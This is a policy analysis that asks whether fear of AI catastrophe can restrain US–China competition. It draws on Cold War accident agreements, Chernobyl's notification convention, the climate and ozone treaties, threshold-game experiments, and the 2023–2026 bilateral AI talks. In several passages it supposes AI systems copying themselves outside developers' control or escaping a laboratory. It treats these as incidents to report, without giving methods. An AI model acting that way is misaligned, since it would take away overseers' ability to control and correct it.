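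A hotline can only carry messages that a government decides to send. In 1983, each side was so suspicious of the other that it might not have believed reassurance even if it had received any. The naval agreement may have worked better because one side could complain about a ship's behaviour without having to believe anything about the other's intentions.

### A convention after Chernobyl

AI accidents will often begin inside a laboratory, where no rival can see them. In this respect they resemble reactor accidents more than collisions at sea. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect in October 1986.

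The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in quantities that matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must immediately report its nature, time and place to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that might be affected. It must then supply details that help other countries protect themselves, such as the likely cause and the amount of radiation released. Governments need not report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

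Governments have a reason to comply with agreements to report nuclear accidents, because other countries can usually detect the radiation. Suppose a government would suffer 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, if it admitted an accident, and 10 units if it were caught hiding one. Hiding the accident would be the better choice only if the chance of discovery were below 20%. Chernobyl's fallout was far too large to hide, but a dangerous AI incident that developers contained inside their own laboratory might have only a small chance of becoming public.

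States don't always admit to an accident, even after others detect it. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak nuclear complex, though Russia denied this. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to be dangerous, so it isn't clear that the convention required a report.

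### What could carry over to AI

The yearly naval meetings are the easiest feature to copy. AI safety specialists from rival countries could meet privately to discuss incidents, suggest changes in practice and get to know the people they would have to call in an emergency. The meetings would be most useful if, like the naval ones, they went ahead even when relations were bad. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans in September 2026 for an AI incident line with China.

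It would be harder to decide which AI incidents must be reported. A nuclear detonation or a cloud of radiation is easy to define, but "loss of control" could describe anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to a system seizing a data centre. A workable rule would list observable events, such as a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, or AI agents breaking into another country's networks. Developers would also need to monitor their systems well enough to notice these events.

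Governments would probably disclose incidents that had already crossed a border more readily than those confined to a laboratory, since the victim might discover them anyway. An AI version of the Chernobyl convention could therefore start with cross-border incidents. It would leave out many of the near misses that could teach other developers most, though specialists could discuss some of those privately without naming the laboratory.

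The 1989 rule on interference with command networks is also useful for AI. If Chinese AI agents disrupted an American military network, the United States could report the interference and ask China to stop the agents without proving that anyone intended an attack. A hostile government might call a deliberate attack an accident, but it would then have to end the attack to keep that excuse believable.

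That rule assumes the responsible state can stop what it started. A government that had lost control of an AI system might need its rival's help to shut down computers in other countries and block the system's access to accounts and networks. A separate convention adopted after Chernobyl provides for emergency assistance, and a similar promise for AI could matter more than the warning. But to help in time, the rival would need to know how the system worked and how it had escaped, and that knowledge might also help it build or attack such a system.

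## Climate change: a shared danger that did not end concern for competitiveness

The Cold War agreements on accidents required each side to give up very little. Climate change is a harder test of whether a shared danger can restrain rivals, because a country that cuts its emissions gives up cheap energy that its competitors may keep using. As with AI, each country adds to the danger and is exposed to what others do. Governments officially acknowledged the danger in 1992, when they adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The United States ratified it that year.

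### Ninety-five votes to none

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on binding emission limits, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any treaty that would set new limits for industrial countries but not for developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) calls the measure non-binding, but no president could ignore it, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

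Byrd didn't dismiss the danger. He objected that a treaty covering only rich countries would drive American industry to the countries it exempted.

The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for developing countries, including China and India, but would have required the United States to bring its emissions in 2008–12 to 7% below their 1990 level. In 1998, the economist Scott Barrett cited a forecast that American emissions would be 4% above the 1990 level by 2000, so meeting the target would mean cutting them by about 11% from the 2000 level. President Clinton's government signed the protocol, but Clinton said he wouldn't send it to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by important developing countries. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, complaining that it exempted most of the world, including China and India. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes Bush citing the Senate's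 95–0 vote as proof of a "clear consensus" that the protocol was unfair and ineffective.

The senators had a point about effectiveness. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006, so a treaty that left China out missed much of the growth in emissions.

The vote is weaker evidence of concern for relative gains than it seems. China's economy was then about a ninth the size of America's, and senators talked mostly about jobs and factories. If a factory moves from Ohio to Guangdong, the United States suffers an absolute loss regardless of what China gains, so even a state with a *k* of zero would object.

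### Why ozone was easier

In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the US Senate approved it unanimously in March 1988. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that many people credit the protocol with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer.

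The Montreal Protocol also favoured developing countries, giving them ten extra years to comply. American senators accepted that, so a double standard can't be the whole reason they opposed Kyoto.

The estimated costs and benefits to the United States differed greatly between the Montreal Protocol and Kyoto. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and yield about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted. With the Montreal Protocol, the benefits rose to about $3.6 trillion. Around 2000, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and yield only $12 billion in benefits. Most later estimates of climate damage are much higher, but an American official who believed such figures had little reason to want Kyoto. Substitutes for CFCs were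 also within reach, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to sell them.

Members of the Montreal Protocol also stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) explains that such penalties can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game like the stag hunt. Suppose a country saves 3 units by staying out but loses 0.5 for every member that refuses to trade with it. It does better to stay out if there are four members and to join if there are ten. Each country therefore wants to join once it expects enough others to join.

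Withholding advanced chips could serve as a similar penalty in an AI agreement, because few companies can make them. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China in order to stay ahead. That leaves it less to threaten China with, so it might have to offer chips as a reward for restraint instead.

### Testing for relative gains

Grieco's formula shows when relative gains could have mattered. Suppose a country spends *c* on protecting the atmosphere and gains *B*, while a rival gains the same *B* and spends nothing. The gap between them is *c*, so the arrangement is worth

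*B* − (1 + *k*)*c*

to the country that pays. It will accept only if its benefit is more than 1 + *k* times its cost. On the EPA's figures, acting alone on ozone would have brought the United States about 65 times what it cost, so *k* would have had to exceed 64 to prevent it. On Nordhaus and Boyer's figures, the United States would have rejected Kyoto with a *k* of zero.

Concern for relative gains can change a country's decision only in the cases in between. Consider a treaty that costs a country 100 and brings it 150. The country would reject the treaty at any *k* above 0.5 if its rival were exempt, but would accept it at any *k* if its rival paid the same. Byrd and Hagel demanded something close to the second arrangement.

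Grundig (2006), in *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains*, compared climate change, ozone and trade to test whether concern for relative gains explains how much states cooperate. He built one model for goods that no one can be excluded from, such as a stable climate, and another for goods that members can restrict to themselves, such as lower tariffs. The models predicted more cooperation on trade and ozone than on climate. He found this pattern and, after considering other explanations, concluded that climate change fits neorealism.

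This is suggestive, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of relative gains from that of the other differences between them. The EPA's figures give reason to expect more cooperation on ozone than on climate even if states ignore their rivals' gains. Vezirgiannidou's *The Kyoto Agreement and the pursuit of relative gains* (2008) examined only one treaty.

Concern for competitiveness may be easier to see in payments between countries. Mark Purdon argues in *Neoclassical realism and international climate change politics* (2014) that some states may hold back from helping poorer countries pay for climate policy because it would send abroad resources they want to keep for future needs. A similar reluctance could limit side payments in an AI agreement, since the obvious recipient would be the main rival.

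### When the danger has a known threshold

Several experiments have tested whether fear of a shared loss is enough to make people cooperate. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept what they had left. If it didn't, they lost everything with a probability that the researchers had announced in advance.

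If everyone paid a fair share, each student was certain to keep €20. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 when the chance of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Reaching the target was therefore worth paying for only when the risk was above 50%. Even at 90%, only five of ten groups reached it. One did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

Many estimates of the risk from AI are closer to the lowest risk that Milinski tested. But his students could lose only the money they had saved, while an AI catastrophe could do far more harm than restraint would.

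Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment held the loss fixed and made the target uncertain instead. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed, but lost €15 if the group missed the target.

When students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups succeeded. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, did not reduce cooperation, and all ten groups that faced it succeeded. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the number needed, including those that were also unsure of the loss, 16 were certain to suffer the loss and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it.

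An uncertain threshold gives each student less reason to contribute. If the threshold is 150 and the group is about to reach it exactly, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses more than €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of a loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment, but the chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the students are in a prisoner's dilemma.

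Uncertainty also made pledges less reliable. When students knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. When they knew only its range, and the loss was fixed, 82% contributed less than they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then worked out how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. If *X* is the loss from crossing the threshold, *c* the price of an expensive chip and *b* what each chip pays every player, cooperation is stable only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

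*X*/(*c* − *b*) = 15/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

The results fitted this prediction closely.

| Chips needed | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

### Warnings

Uncertainty about a threshold may shrink as people approach it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning halfway through a game would increase cooperation. Their 240 participants played in groups of six over ten rounds. 90% of groups contributed at least $120 when they knew that was the threshold, but only 30% did when it could be anything from $0 to $240. When a surprise announcement narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, the figure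 was 70%, though with ten groups in each version the increase was not statistically significant. With a vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, it was only 40%.

Groups were also less likely to avert a known danger when doing so cost more. In Hurlstone, White and Newell, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, 750 people played a game in groups of five. Every group reached a known threshold that required half of the members' money, but only 64% reached one that required three-quarters of it. When the costlier threshold was uncertain, 28% of groups contributed enough to reach its average value. Warning groups partway through that the threshold was higher than expected didn't significantly increase that share.

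### An unknown threshold for AI

If there is a level of capability beyond which developers lose control of AI, nobody knows where it is, so a government can always tell itself that one more training run adds very little risk. Governments also disagree about the odds, which leaves them worse off than the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, who knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, and that uncertainty did the most damage when players didn't know the threshold's probability distribution either.

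The players also had no rivals. A player who held back chips saved money but gained no power over the others, so the temptation to race for AI could be much stronger than the temptation to hold back chips.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, however, a larger loss lets cooperation survive more uncertainty. With a range of 100 chips, cooperation would be stable if the loss were €95 instead of €15. A government that considered losing control far worse than giving up the race might therefore hold back even without knowing where the threshold was. It would still need to expect its rivals to do the same, because contributing nothing is also a stable outcome in this game.

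A warning about AI would probably be less precise than the ones in these experiments. An accident might show that one system was dangerous without showing how far developers could safely have gone with a different design.

Governments could agree on a limit of their own, such as the cap on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed for AI companies. But a developer that went slightly over it might suffer no harm, so fear of the danger wouldn't be enough to make developers comply. Governments would have to enforce the limit with penalties, as the Montreal Protocol did.

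### Conflict inside countries

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger drew on statistics, archives and interviews and found that governments often adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do. The European Union, for example, opened its carbon market in 2005, although the United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol four years earlier. Aklin and Mildenberger therefore challenge the idea that countries fail to act on climate change mainly because they fear that others will free-ride. If that were the main reason, governments would act when others do and stop when others stop.

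They think conflict within countries explains the record at least as well. Climate policy hurts some industries, such as coal, and helps others, and what a government does depends on which side is stronger. A coal company that wants to block a treaty has good reason to talk about China, whether or not China is why it objects. The Byrd–Hagel vote is hard to interpret because a senator from West Virginia would be expected to oppose Kyoto under either explanation.

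Rivalry still matters in their argument, since complaints about foreign competitors are useful to an industry only because voters and politicians care about them. But the argument suggests that an agreement with China wouldn't by itself persuade American AI companies to accept limits. It also suggests that a country might restrain its own companies without waiting for a treaty, if the people who feared the technology had enough political influence.

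### Paris and the border charge

The 2015 Paris Agreement dropped Kyoto's sharp division between rich and poor countries. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. China promised that its emissions would peak around 2030. According to Inside Climate News, Barrett thinks the agreement gives countries too little assurance that others will do their share.

Including China in the Paris Agreement didn't end American opposition. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement, he complained that it let China increase its emissions for 13 years. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden, and left again on 27 January 2026. That month, Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention. In February, the EPA revoked its own 2009 finding that greenhouse gases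 endanger public health and welfare. A government may stop recognizing a danger after an election, so an AI agreement that depended on that recognition could be fragile too.

No other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement by the time the second US withdrawal took effect. This supports Aklin and Mildenberger's argument, since a government worried mainly about other countries free-riding had an obvious excuse to leave.

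The European Union has tried to cut emissions without putting its own industries at a disadvantage. Since 1 January 2026, its border charge has applied to the carbon emitted in producing imported steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will start paying in 2027 for goods brought in during 2026. Suppose making a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions and the European carbon price is €80 a tonne. Once the charge is fully phased in, in 2034, the importer will owe the same €160 as a European producer, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge is much smaller at first because European producers still receive many of their emission permits free.

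The EU's carbon charge on imports protects European companies only at home. In other markets, they still face competitors that pay no carbon price. China and India have objected to the charge, but it gives exporting countries a reason to price carbon themselves and keep the revenue. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though it also had domestic reasons to do so.

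Governments could copy this approach by admitting foreign AI systems to their markets only if their developers had passed the same safety checks as domestic developers. This would reduce the commercial cost of being careful. It wouldn't compensate a country for falling behind in military AI, because a rival's armed forces don't need access to that country's market.

### How AI differs

Nearly 200 countries have joined the Paris Agreement, whereas a useful agreement on AI might need only the United States, China and a few others. Inspectors would also have far less to watch in a few companies' data centres than in the world's power stations, farms and vehicles. But as Snidal found, relative gains matter most when there are only two competitors.

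States also have much more to gain from competing over AI than from avoiding emissions cuts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2022 that limiting warming to 2°C would reduce world output in 2050 by 1.3–2.7%, not counting the damage avoided. Governments have found even that loss hard to accept. A country that burns more coal than its rival may get cheaper energy, but it can't expect to dominate the world. A government that believed superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage would be giving up far more by holding back.

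Governments also have less time to act on AI than they had on climate change. The Paris Agreement came eighteen years after the Kyoto Protocol, and although China's emissions nearly tripled in between, governments could still try again. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a failed agreement might leave no time for another. The speed could also help, because politicians who neglect climate change leave most of the harm to their successors, whereas a loss of control over AI might come while the leaders who allowed the race are still in office.

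Cheap substitutes made it easier to limit both CFCs and fossil fuels. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2020, partly because China was competing to dominate the industry. For AI, the nearest substitute would be weaker or more specialised systems that provided most of the economic benefits without the danger. These would make it easier for a government that mainly wanted growth to give up superintelligence, but would not help one that wanted a decisive advantage.

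## What the United States and China have agreed about AI risk

The American and Chinese governments have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since 2023. Their dealings are the most direct test of whether a shared danger can restrain an AI race. If fear of losing control outweighs their rivalry, they should be negotiating limits on how far or fast their developers go, and ways to check compliance. If the rivalry is stronger, they will probably talk, agree on a few ways to handle accidents, and keep trying to get ahead of each other.

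So far, they have announced no agreement that would slow AI development.

| Date | Place | What the two governments accepted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, Britain | Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, including through problems of control | What each country must do about it |
| May 2024 | Geneva | An exchange of views | Whether to meet again |
| November 2024 | Lima | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
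| May 2026 | Beijing | A government dialogue on AI | What it should achieve |
| September 2026 | Washington | A continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to a US official | How this would work |

### From Bletchley to Lima

At Bletchley Park, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in a declaration on AI safety. It warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" but set no rules for developers. That warning is the closest the two governments have come to describing loss of control in a text they both accepted.

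Later that month, President Biden and President Xi agreed to hold bilateral talks, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The two governments issued no joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest.

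In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the 2026 talks produced anything, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The United States conceded little, because the Pentagon had already adopted the same rule in 2022. The agreement also covers a choice that governments make deliberately, whereas an AI that escaped control would act without anyone's permission.

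The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed in January 2025. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Claude Mythos Preview, a new AI model, seems to have led the two governments to resume talks. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said that the model had alarmed both governments, and that the two sides had quietly discussed an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Given what Mythos could do to software, officials may have feared cyberattacks more than loss of control.

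*Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, said before the first meeting that it was unlikely to solve any major problem and might at most settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

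The officials who met in New York on 20 September were mainly economic officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks, and the top US trade official also took part, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

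Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published almost identical terms. They agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The Chinese version, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), also includes a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

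The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", and the White House said both sides had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese text still calls it AI. The phrase is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" doesn't mean that the two governments agree that superintelligence in the usual sense would be dangerous, or even that they expect it.

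### What the incident channel could do

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Such alerts would probably cover AI agents breaking into a foreign power grid, but perhaps not a model that tried to escape from a laboratory and failed. It also isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, the governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

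Even so, the channel could help to prevent a war. One Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose Chinese AI agents disrupt an American network, and US officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. If China would send an alert after 80% of accidents, and would falsely report 20% of attacks as accidents, an alert should raise the officials' estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 80%.

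With the same numbers, silence lowers the probability of an accident to 20%. Once a channel exists, a government that fails to use it looks guiltier than it would have without one. Vague rules are therefore dangerous, because one government may stay silent about an event that only the other considers an incident. And if China were as likely to send an alert after an attack as after an accident, the alert wouldn't help US officials determine which had happened.

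The channel does much less to prevent loss of control. It doesn't require anyone to test models for safety or to stop training a dangerous one.

### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to next exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan involved no commitment to slow AI development.

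Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. He also gave a narrower version, under which AI would not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The narrower rule might let an AI system choose individual targets once a person had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

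The claim that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" is weaker. It comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's account of Trump's interview with NBC. In that account, Trump said it was good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". Even if the quotation is accurate, it describes a shared attitude rather than an agreement that anyone could carry out.

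The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), confirms neither claim. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about the security risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version, but it only states what Xi wants, and the account attributes no promise about military AI to either leader.

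It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes described it as still due on 17 November, and neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions a separate round. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the round. No published result, such as a definition of an incident or a plan for joint tests, shows that the dialogue has moved beyond the September terms.

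### Chip controls and the competition

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while the country tried to build its own chip industry.

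The chip export controls look like direct evidence that the United States cares about relative gains, because it is giving up sales to hold China back. Suppose a batch of chips is worth 10 to the United States as income and 30 to China as computing power. In Grieco's formula, the sale is worth 10 − 20*k* to the United States, where *k* is its sensitivity to relative gains, so it would refuse the sale if *k* were above 0.5.

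But a government with a *k* of zero might also refuse to sell the chips. Bessent called maintaining the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. If selling the chips caused more damage than the income was worth, the United States would lose from the sale in absolute terms. The controls are also compatible with fear of losing control of AI, since they slow China and could give the United States more time for safety work, but the US government hasn't said it will use the time that way.

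The United States could instead offer chips as a reward for restraint. Brookings says the two sides still have to settle how the dialogue relates to chip controls, among other questions. So far, the United States has treated chips as a way to stay ahead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the latest restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

China has objected to being left out of an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States signed with nine other countries. When a reporter asked about the agreement on 16 November, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and said that countries shouldn't form closed, exclusive groups around it, as Zeng (2026) reported for China News Service.

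### How the leaders describe the danger

Trump's statements about AI have changed quickly. On 14 September 2026, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. When he agreed to the incident channel later that month, he was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By early November, according to Reuters, he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

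Trump has therefore moved from dismissing the danger to accepting some precautions, but he still doesn't want them to make the United States lose its lead. A government with that view can agree to an incident channel, which hardly affects the race, but would have trouble accepting a limit on training.

The White House has also ruled out global governance of AI, the most obvious route to worldwide limits. After the Washington summit, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, however, wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This disagreement wouldn't prevent a limit that applied only to the two countries, but neither leader is reported to have proposed one in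 Shenzhen.

Xi has been more consistent in calling for human control, but his words are also hard to interpret. China is behind in the race, so limits that froze both countries' progress might hold back the United States more. A Chinese leader could therefore favour such limits without being especially afraid of AI, just as an American leader could oppose them despite private worries. In his published remarks in Shenzhen, Xi also did not name any limit that China would accept on its own developers.

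### First step, substitute or bargaining chip

Optimists see the incident channel as a beginning. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said the emphasis on regular meetings between officials and crisis management could make the relationship more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A dialogue may also work without much trust. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, an American participant in long-running unofficial talks on military AI, says the talks have relied on mutual interest rather than trust.

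The Cold War gives this view only limited support. The superpowers signed their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents a year before they first limited their missiles, but they were already negotiating those limits. The United States and China have announced no negotiations over limits on AI. The steps they have taken so far are also too easy to be the kind of signal Kydd had in mind, since a government with no intention of slowing down could still agree to a hotline.

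A less generous interpretation is that the talks are a substitute for limits and let both governments look responsible while they race. Neither has committed to slowing down, which fits this interpretation well. But talks can replace limits only if the governments would otherwise have adopted limits, and there is little sign of that. The expert quoted by aisafetychina considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrow cooperation, such as exchanges on safety testing and exercises that rehearse an AI crisis. If she is right, refusing narrow agreements would leave the two countries without any agreement.

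The talks may also be part of a bargain over trade and other disputes, which would explain why the Treasury and China's chief trade negotiator led them. AI comes seventh of eight in the Chinese list of results from Washington, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas. China's Foreign Ministry describes the AI dialogue as part of a broader "relationship of strategic stability". But trade bargaining is a weaker explanation for the content of the talks, since a government that only wanted lower tariffs or more soybean sales would have little reason to ask for a channel to report AI accidents.

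If the talks depend on the rest of the relationship, they could end when it deteriorates. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could cause a major setback in relations. An AI incident would be most dangerous during such a crisis, when each side would be most likely to suspect an attack. The incident channel would therefore be more useful if both governments promised to keep it open even if the dialogue ended.

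The record fits the prediction that the two governments would talk and take narrow steps to prevent accidents much better than the prediction that they would agree to limits. The reason is unclear. They may not think loss of control is likely, or they may think it is and still value the lead more. Bessent's remarks suggest a mixture, since he speaks of shared risks but also treats American superiority as protection against China's AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An agreed definition of an incident would make the channel more useful, but an offer to trade chips for verified limits, or to postpone a large training run, would be better evidence of how much either government fears losing control of AI.
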